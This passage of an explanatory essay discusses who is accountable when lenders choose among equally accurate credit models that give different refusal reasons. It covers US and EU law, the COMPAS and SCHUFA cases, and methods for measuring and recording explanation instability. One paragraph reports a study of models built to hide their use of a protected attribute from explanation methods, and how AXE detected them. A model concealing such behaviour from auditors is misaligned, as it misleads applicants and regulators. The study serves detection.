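The gap is only 0.2 points, so another sample of loans could easily have put the scorecard first. The program's ranking therefore gives the team almost no reason to prefer the trees. If the team follows the ranking, the reasons in the refusal letters will depend on which loans happened to be in the test.

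This team also has the weakest excuse for not knowing the alternatives, because the program has just built them. If the program deletes the rejected models by default, the company that sells it shares some of the accountability, because it makes it harder for every customer to compare the models' reasons.

The table applies the tests to all four cases.

| Case | Who controlled the choice? | Who could know the alternatives? | Who can put things right? |
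| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender builds its own model | The lender | The lender | The lender |
| Lender buys a score | The developer chose the model, and the lender chose to buy the score | The developer directly, the lender by asking or by testing rival scores | The lender can change the decision, and the developer can change the model |
| Court uses a secret tool, as in *Loomis* | Northpointe built the tool, and the corrections department selected it | Northpointe, and to some extent the department | The judge can disregard the score, the department can replace the tool, and Northpointe can disclose the method |
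| Software picks the most accurate model | The team that set the criterion | The team, if the software keeps the rejected models | The team |

### Where the law places the duty

US credit law requires the lender to give Ben the reasons even if it bought the score, so he only has to ask the lender. When a credit report contributed to a refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it.

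According to court rulings quoted in the CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, requiring lenders to explain their decisions discourages them from discriminating and lets applicants correct mistakes. The rule puts this pressure on the right party if the lender built the model. If the lender bought a score, the developer made most of the choices that determine the reasons but doesn't have to explain the refusal to anyone, so it faces that pressure only if lenders ask difficult questions before they buy.

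The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about an applicant to a lender, which then refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

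The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was worried about a gap in people's protection, because if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the lender alone would have a duty to share information that only SCHUFA had. In terms of the three tests, the Court placed a duty on the party with the knowledge. It later spelled out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what such a company has to explain.

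Under this rule, SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know. If one lender follows the score in 990 of every 1,000 cases and another treats it as a minor consideration, the same score is a decision for the first lender's applicants but probably not for the second's. The Court set no numerical threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on the score. Lenders also keep their own duties to explain, so an applicant may have two parties to ask.

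Reliance also matters in *Loomis*, where Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Wisconsin tries to keep the judge responsible by forbidding heavy reliance, whereas the EU court accepted that heavy reliance happens and made the scoring company answer for it. The EU's approach is better for explaining the score itself, because judges can't learn how COMPAS works from rules about how to use it.

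The EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers different duties. As Frohnapfel and colleagues explain, most of the requirements for high-risk systems fall on the developer under Article 16. Article 26 requires deployers to use the system as the developer intended and to make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. A lender that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

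Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the legal developer of the modified system in place of the original developer. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the original developer's compliance assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A lender that bought a scorecard and replaced it with its own boosted trees would probably take over the developer's duties. It probably would not if it only started measuring applicants' points from the average instead of the maximum, although its letters to applicants might change just as much.

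It is less clear who the deployer is when a lender buys only a score. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. If the agency runs the model and sends the lender the score, the agency could argue it only supplied information, and the lender could argue it never used the system. One of them must be the deployer for the Act to work as intended. The courts may have to decide which, but probably not soon, since the duties for credit scoring don't apply until December 2, 2027.

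### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. The first is the problem of "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is to blame for a failure. The other three are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, is a standard example of many hands. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak investigation of early reports all contributed, and the accidents might not have been fatal if any one of these had been absent.

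Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning makes the problem worse. One group defines the task, another chooses the model type, others train and compare the candidates, and another monitors the result. Some components may come from other companies. Harm can start at any of these stages, including the choice of settings or random seeds. They consider tracing the harm to its source technically difficult but not impossible.

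Having many hands makes it harder to find the accountable parties, but it doesn't reduce what each of them has to answer for. Suppose a developer could offer either of two scorecards, and a lender could measure shortfalls from either the maximum or the average. The applicant gets 90 points on both scorecards, and the lender refuses anyone below 100. (Scorecard X is the one from the earlier example, and the numbers for Y are also invented.)

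| Scorecard | Input | Applicant's points | Below maximum | Below average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Payment history | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| X | Credit use | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Y | Payment history | 55 | 25 | 3 |
| Y | Credit use | 35 | 45 | 25 |

The letter gives payment history as the main reason only if the developer offers scorecard X and the lender measures from the maximum. Either of them could have changed the reason alone, so each had control over it and cannot use the other's contribution as an excuse.

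In practice, the people blamed for a failure may not be the ones who had control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, along with the people who designed and managed it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct display of a critical water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

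The loan officer who takes Ben's angry phone call is in a similar position. The officer didn't choose the model, can't see how it works and has only the letter to explain the refusal. But Elish studied accidents, and a refused loan doesn't lead to a crash investigation or front-page headlines, so her cases don't show how often applicants blame staff. An essay on AIhub extends the idea to systems that seem to be working, where the nearest human catches errors before they do damage and the technology gets the credit. If loan officers quietly overturn the strangest refusals, managers may conclude that the model's reasons are more sensible than they are.

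The lender is much less of a crumple zone than the loan officer, even though US law makes the lender explain a score that another company designed. The lender decided to buy the score, profits from using it and could have demanded information as a condition of the purchase. The judge in *Loomis* falls between the two, with no say over which tool the state used but full authority to ignore it.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue that a description of a model's rules is often not enough to judge whether those rules are justified. People may also need to know how the developers built the model and why they made the choices they did. For Ben, this would mean learning why the lender uses the trees, as well as that his short history counted against him. Only the people who made that choice can explain it, so if the lender bought the score,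 its developer would have to take part.

An explanation of how the model was developed may be of little use to Ben, who wants a loan. A regulator could do more with it by comparing explanations from several lenders and asking for the evidence behind them. Under Bovens's idea of a forum, a developer can be accountable to a regulator for its choice of model, while the lender is accountable to Ben for the letter.

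Cooper and colleagues also suggest strict liability for some harms that many people contribute to. The party best placed to prevent the harm would pay for it even if nobody could prove that it was at fault. This works well for a clear injury, such as a radiation overdose, but is harder to apply to the reasons people are given. If Ben follows an accurate letter and uses $5,000 of his savings to pay down debt, a court might not see any loss, because he owes less. The party best placed to prevent the problem could also be either the developer, who can compare models, or the lender, who decides when to replace one.

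### Who benefits from harmless-looking reasons?

The moral hazard that Hancox-Li describes, of picking a model because its reasons look acceptable, can affect both lenders and developers. A lender would rather send letters citing "length of credit history" than a reason that invites a complaint, a newspaper story or a visit from a regulator, so developers prefer to sell scores whose reasons their customers are comfortable sending.

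Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that an explanation naming only a few factors gives whoever writes it considerable power over what the applicant learns. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues went further in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They argued that when the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to serve the law's aims, because the recipient can't tell whether the other party has picked the version that suits it. Choosing among models gives the explaining party more of this freedom, even when the models are readable.

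Lenders have some incentives to give accurate, useful reasons for refusing credit. Useful reasons help refused applicants become customers later, and Congress expected the US notice requirement to benefit competition in the credit market. A lender that writes misleading refusal letters also risks breaking the law. But these incentives mainly discourage false or useless reasons, and do little to stop a lender from preferring one accurate set of reasons to another.

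The evidence that organisations act on this interest is indirect. In the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani described earlier, people trusted a model more when its explanation left out race and gender, so an organisation can gain trust by giving convenient reasons. Cooper and colleagues note that when ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, its developer, Northpointe, pointed to a definition of fairness under which no bias appeared. Northpointe chose this favourable measure after the event, though there were serious arguments for it. The dispute doesn't show that the company chose its model for the reasons people would be given.

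Proving that a lender did so would be difficult, because a self-interested choice and an innocent one can produce the same letters. A lender might choose a scorecard because its staff can read it, because its reasons attract fewer complaints, or both. An investigator would need to see the models the lender rejected and the reasons those models would have produced, and to find out what the people making the choice knew about the difference.

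## How should a model be chosen, and what should be recorded and disclosed?

A lender that prefers a readable model first needs to know how much accuracy it would give up and whether its staff would use the model better. If several models are still good enough, it can compare the reasons they give or combine them into one model. Either way, someone has to decide which models to consider, so the lender should record that decision.

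### What a simpler model costs

A simple model may be about as accurate as the best complex one, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when to expect this. They start from the Rashomon ratio, the share of all the models under consideration that are in the Rashomon set.

A simplified case shows why a high ratio helps. Suppose a share r of the complex models are good, and the simple models are a random sample of n of them. The chance that at least one simple model is good is

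1 − (1 − r)^n.

With 500 simple models, this is 99.3 percent if r is 1 percent, but only 39 percent if r is 0.1 percent.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random, so their main theorem instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ of it, and that the error measure is smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is also large compared with δ, it contains at least as many simple models as the largest number of good models that are all more than 2δ apart. Under these conditions, a large set should contain several accurate simple models, which may give different reasons.

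Most of these conditions are hard to check in practice, so Semenova and colleagues also ran five algorithms, including logistic regression and single decision trees, on 38 data sets. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees at a time, each with seven levels of questions. On the data sets with the highest ratios, the five algorithms' results were within about 5 percent of each other. These ratios were still only around 10⁻³⁷ percent, so they were high only compared with those of the other data sets.

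Based on this finding, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a rule of thumb that if many different algorithms perform about equally well, an accurate simple model may exist and is worth looking for. A lender would need the algorithms' accuracy to differ by less than five percentage points, because a gap that large would mean 500 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants.

Rudin and colleagues argue that simple models often do well on data about people because the outcomes are noisy. A credit file can't predict who will fall ill or lose a job, and a complex model may fit chance patterns in the training data instead of real ones. On the FICO credit data, accuracy ranged from 69.7 percent for a random forest to 73.8 percent for the two-layer additive model. The results varied by about two points between test samples, so the additive model may not be the best, but there is no sign that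 its readability reduced its accuracy. The seven-leaf tree described earlier did about as well, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds.

Simple models do worse on other data. In Breiman's test on letters, the single tree made more than three times as many errors as the forest. In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression was on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. However, that gap is for one simple model on its default settings, and the main comparison didn't include an additive model that divides inputs into ranges or a carefully optimised small tree. A lender should therefore compare its best black box with the best readable model it can build, using its own loan data.

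### Switching models also changes decisions

A lender that switches from boosted trees to a scorecard only to improve the reasons it gives will also change some decisions. In the earlier example with 10,000 held-out loans, there were 1,000 loans that only one of the two models got right, so switching changes the decision on all 1,000, even though it adds only 20 mistakes.

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, describe two ways to measure how much predictions differ among good models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching from one good model to another. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one good model gives a different prediction. Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17 percent and an ambiguity of 44 percent in the COMPAS data.

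Both measures can exaggerate the conflict when scores are close to the threshold. The scorecard approves Carla at 17 percent risk and the trees refuse her at 23 percent, though they nearly agree about her risk. Hsu and Calmon therefore propose measuring the spread of the scores themselves. If model i gives a person the probabilities p_i, the Rashomon Capacity is

2^C, where C = max_w min_q Σ_i w_i D(p_i ‖ q).

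Here q is a compromise forecast, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here in bits), and w is the weighting of the models that makes the spread largest. For a yes-or-no outcome, the capacity runs from 1, when every model gives the same score, to 2, when some models give a probability of 0 percent and others give 100 percent. It is about 1.003 for Carla's two scores and about 1.64 for an applicant with scores of 5 and 95 percent. Carla's decision depends on where the lender set the threshold, while the other applicant's depends on a large difference between the models' estimates of risk.

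### Do people use readable models better?

A lender might accept a small loss of accuracy if its staff could catch a readable model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

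People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Following the model would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than they were.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't.

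Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out unusual apartments. A lender could try flagging unusual applications and asking loan officers to form a view before they see the score.

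The participants were members of the public estimating house prices, so trained loan officers might behave differently. The experiments also didn't test Rudin's argument that readable models help people find wrong entries and work out how much they mattered. Still, the experiments give a lender good reason to test whether its own staff catch a scorecard's mistakes before assuming they will.

### A score for how stable the reasons are

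If several models are accurate enough, the lender can check whether they give a person similar reasons. One way is to use Thackshanaramana's reliability score, the average rank correlation mentioned earlier. For k models and a person x,

R(x) = 2 / [k(k − 1)] × Σ_{i<j} ρ(φ_i(x), φ_j(x)),

where φ_i(x) is the list of attributions from model i. Above 0.7, Thackshanaramana considers an explanation stable enough to report with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the lender should call it tentative. Below 0.5, it should not treat any single explanation as definitive, and in a COMPAS example with a score of 0.38, Thackshanaramana recommends sending the case to a human reviewer.

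The evidence for these thresholds is the gap reported earlier between 89.2 and 34.1 percent agreement with a fifth model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that these percentages come from the same data used to set the thresholds, so the score may separate new cases less well.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on the mix of models. Suppose that, for one applicant, all boosted-tree models give identical rankings, all scorecards give identical rankings, and the correlation between a boosted-tree model and a scorecard is 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

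| Models compared | Pairs with correlation 1 | Pairs with correlation 0.2 | Score | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 boosted-tree models, 1 scorecard | 10 | 5 | 0.73 | report with confidence |
| 3 boosted-tree models, 1 scorecard | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | call it tentative |
| 2 boosted-tree models, 2 scorecards | 2 | 4 | 0.47 | not definitive |

The applicant and the two competing rankings are the same in every row. A lender could get a high score by adding near-copies of its favourite model. Averaging within each model type first would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide which types to include.

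### Reporting only what good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, take a stricter approach. They report that one input matters more than another only if it does so in every model in the Rashomon set, and they leave out any input that raises the prediction in some good models and lowers it in others. This produces a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs have no ranking.

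They use five neural networks trained on artificial data to show why averaging isn't enough. Two inputs were equally important by design, but four networks ranked the second above the first. Averaging the rankings also put the second input on top, with a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1. But the network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five. The stricter rule correctly ranks neither input above the other.

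For additive models fitted by least squares, Laberge and colleagues can check agreement with an exact formula. Let s be the difference between two attributions in the best model, and m the extra squared error that the analyst allows. Among the good models, the difference then ranges from

s − c√m to s + c√m,

where c depends on the data and the person's inputs. The models agree on the order if this range doesn't include zero. Suppose s = 3 and c = 2. If m = 1, the range is 1 to 5, and the models agree. If m = 4, it is −1 to 7, and they don't.

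How much the analyst can say therefore depends on the margin of extra error allowed. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of statements on which all the models within the margin agree, and choosing a margin where a slight increase would change that share little. For a model of house prices, they allowed $200 of extra error. The best model counted the lack of a garage against the cheapest house, but other good models didn't, so they left the garage out of the explanation.

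Laberge and colleagues also compared two defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS article, a 22-year-old black man with a score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. They fitted their own models to the COMPAS scores and kept those within 2 percent of the lowest loss. In the best model, race helped to explain the younger man's higher score. In some others, it counted in the opposite direction. In all the models they kept, age was among the most important reasons. These findings are about models that imitate COMPAS, as Laberge and colleagues point out, and COMPAS itself could work differently.

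A lender couldn't base its refusal letters on such a consensus. The scorecard attributes 6 points of Ben's risk to his debts and 3 to his short history, whereas the trees attribute none to his debts and 26 to his short history. Only his short history counted against him in both models, so the consensus leaves out his debts. But if the lender used the scorecard, his debts were the main reason for the refusal, and US law requires the letter to give that reason. The lender could still use the consensus internally to see which reasons would remain if it changed models.

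Fisher and colleagues report a range instead of an ordering. They measure how much a model f relies on an input with the scrambling test used on the FICO models:

MR(f) = (error with the input scrambled) / (error without scrambling).

A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the good models. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the input.

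The FICO models show how much the range depends on which models the analyst includes. For the share of revolving credit in use, Rudin and colleagues found values of 1.00 for the two-layer additive model, 1.03 for boosted trees, 1.12 for a support vector machine (another complex model) and 1.23 for logistic regression. Leaving out logistic regression narrows the range from 1.00–1.23 to 1.00–1.12. A search of the whole Rashomon set could find a wider range.

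Fisher and colleagues hope that such a range reflects the prediction problem more than one analyst's choices, but the analyst still has to choose the type of model, the reference model and the margin. Fisher and colleagues also did not settle how to calculate the range for neural networks. Like other measures of overall importance, the range can't show whether Ben's letter would change.

### Combining the models

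A lender could avoid choosing between the scorecard and the trees by averaging their scores. The average would itself be a model, and a letter explaining it would be accurate. Averaging many models that differ only in their random seeds would also make the reasons depend less on chance.

But the lender would have to choose the weights. As Laberge and colleagues note, SHAP attributions for an average of models are the average of the models' attributions. If the scorecard has weight w and the trees have weight 1 − w, Ben's attributions are

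debts: 6w, and short history: 3w + 26(1 − w).

With equal weights, his debts count for 3 and his short history for 14.5, so his short history is the main reason. With 90 percent of the weight on the scorecard, his debts count for 5.4 and his short history for 5.3, so his debts narrowly come first. The main reason now depends on the choice of weights, as it previously depended on the choice of model. The combined model is also harder to read than the scorecard.

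Hsu and Calmon also mention the option of picking a good model at random. If lenders did this independently, an applicant who scores badly under one model would be less likely to be refused by every lender. But two applicants with identical files could receive different reasons from the same lender, and the lender would still have to decide which models to include in the draw.

### Testing explanations without a correct answer

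Researchers often judge an explanation by comparing it with one they assume to be correct. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, a method that doesn't need that comparison. It tests whether the inputs that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output.

Suppose an explanation of the scorecard's decision about Ben ranks his debts as the most important input. AXE finds the past applicants whose debts are closest to his and checks whether the scorecard refused most of them. If it did, AXE has correctly predicted his refusal from his debts alone. AXE repeats this for every applicant, using the top inputs from each person's explanation. The quality score is the share of correct predictions. The analyst can vary how many top inputs to use and combine the results.

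Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, used AXE on models designed to hide their use of a protected attribute by behaving differently on unrealistic inputs. AXE detected the false explanations every time. It uses only real records, so the models' behavior on unrealistic inputs did not affect its results.

However, AXE is meant for judging explanations of a model already chosen. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ when models work differently. "Debts" could therefore score well as an explanation of the scorecard, and "short history" as an explanation of the trees. AXE would help the lender reject a bad explanation of either model, but not decide which model to use.

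AXE also can't distinguish inputs that always go together. In the earlier example, every applicant with a short history also had few accounts, so both inputs predicted the model's decisions equally well. An explanation citing the number of accounts would get the same quality score as one citing the short history, even if the model used only the history. A US lender that relied on AXE alone could therefore send a letter citing a factor its system never scored.

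### A selection record

No remedy determines which models a lender should compare, but the lender can record how it decided. Suppose it trains four types of model and tests them on 10,000 held-out loans. (The numbers in the rest of this section are invented.) The boosted trees predict 80.3 percent of the loans correctly, the scorecard 80.1 percent, a neural network 79.9 percent and a small decision tree 78.9 percent.

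Before training, the lender set an accuracy margin of 0.6 percentage points. That is about twice the standard error of the difference between two models, estimated from last year's candidates, so chance could easily explain a smaller gap. The small tree falls outside the margin. The lender had also decided to pick, from the remaining models, one whose score its staff could recompute by hand, so it picks the scorecard.

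It then looks at 1,500 past applicants whom all three remaining models refuse. It uses the same explanation method and reference point for every model, and considers only inputs that counted against the applicant. The trees and the scorecard give different main reasons for 540 people, or 36 percent. All three models give the same main reason for 750, or 50 percent.

| Item | The lender's entry | Does existing law ask for it? |
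| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates tried | Four types, with their accuracy, the number of versions trained and copies of the rejected models | US bank guidance suggests comparing models in some cases but doesn't require it. Keeping the rejected models is a proposal. |
| Accuracy margin | 0.6 points, set before training | Proposal |
| Criteria and rationale | Within the margin, prefer a score that staff can recompute | US bank guidance covers documenting key modelling choices, and the EU AI Act will require developers to record their rationale from December 2, 2027. Fixing the criteria beforehand is a proposal. |
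| Explanation method | Points below the average of all applicants | US credit rules accept this method. Recording why the lender chose it is a proposal. |
| Changes in the main reason | 36 percent between the scorecard and the trees, and all three models agree for 50 percent | Proposal |
| Changes in decisions | 1,000 of 10,000 between the scorecard and the trees | Proposal |
| Approval | The head of credit, after reading sample letters from all three models, with the date | Proposal |
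| Reasons given to the applicant | The principal reasons under the scorecard | Required by US credit law |
| Note about the model | How the lender ranked the reasons, and how long it expects to use the scorecard | Proposal |

The entry on changed decisions follows Hsu and Calmon's proposal that developers report such conflicts in model cards (short public descriptions of a model). The lender could add the conflict ratio for applicants whose decisions are especially uncertain. A lender that bought the score would have to ask the developer for most of these entries.

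The lender needs to set the margin and criteria early because changing them later can easily make the results look better. If it dropped the neural network, it could report that all the models agreed on the main reason for 64 percent of the applicants instead of 50. If it widened the margin to let in the small tree, that figure could only stay the same or fall. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues guarded against a similar temptation by registering their hypotheses before they collected data, and one of their main predictions was wrong. A lender could still run trials in secret before it opened the record, so someone outside the modelling team should approve the criteria and have access to the training logs.

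The lender also has to find suitable candidates. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng propose an algorithm that searches for a small set of good models with very different attributions. In their tests, it found a range of explanations similar to or wider than that found by exhaustive methods, using up to about 100 times fewer models. A lender could use it to check whether a reason could change without needing as many models. It wouldn't show how often the reason changes among good models in general, because the algorithm looks for unusual ones.

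Ben doesn't need the whole record. His letter should give his debts as the main reason and his short history as the second, because those are the scorecard's reasons. The lender could add that it ranked the reasons by comparing him with the average applicant, and that another model might rank them differently. Most usefully, it could say how long it expects to keep using the scorecard, so that Ben can judge whether paying off $5,000 now is likely to get him the loan.
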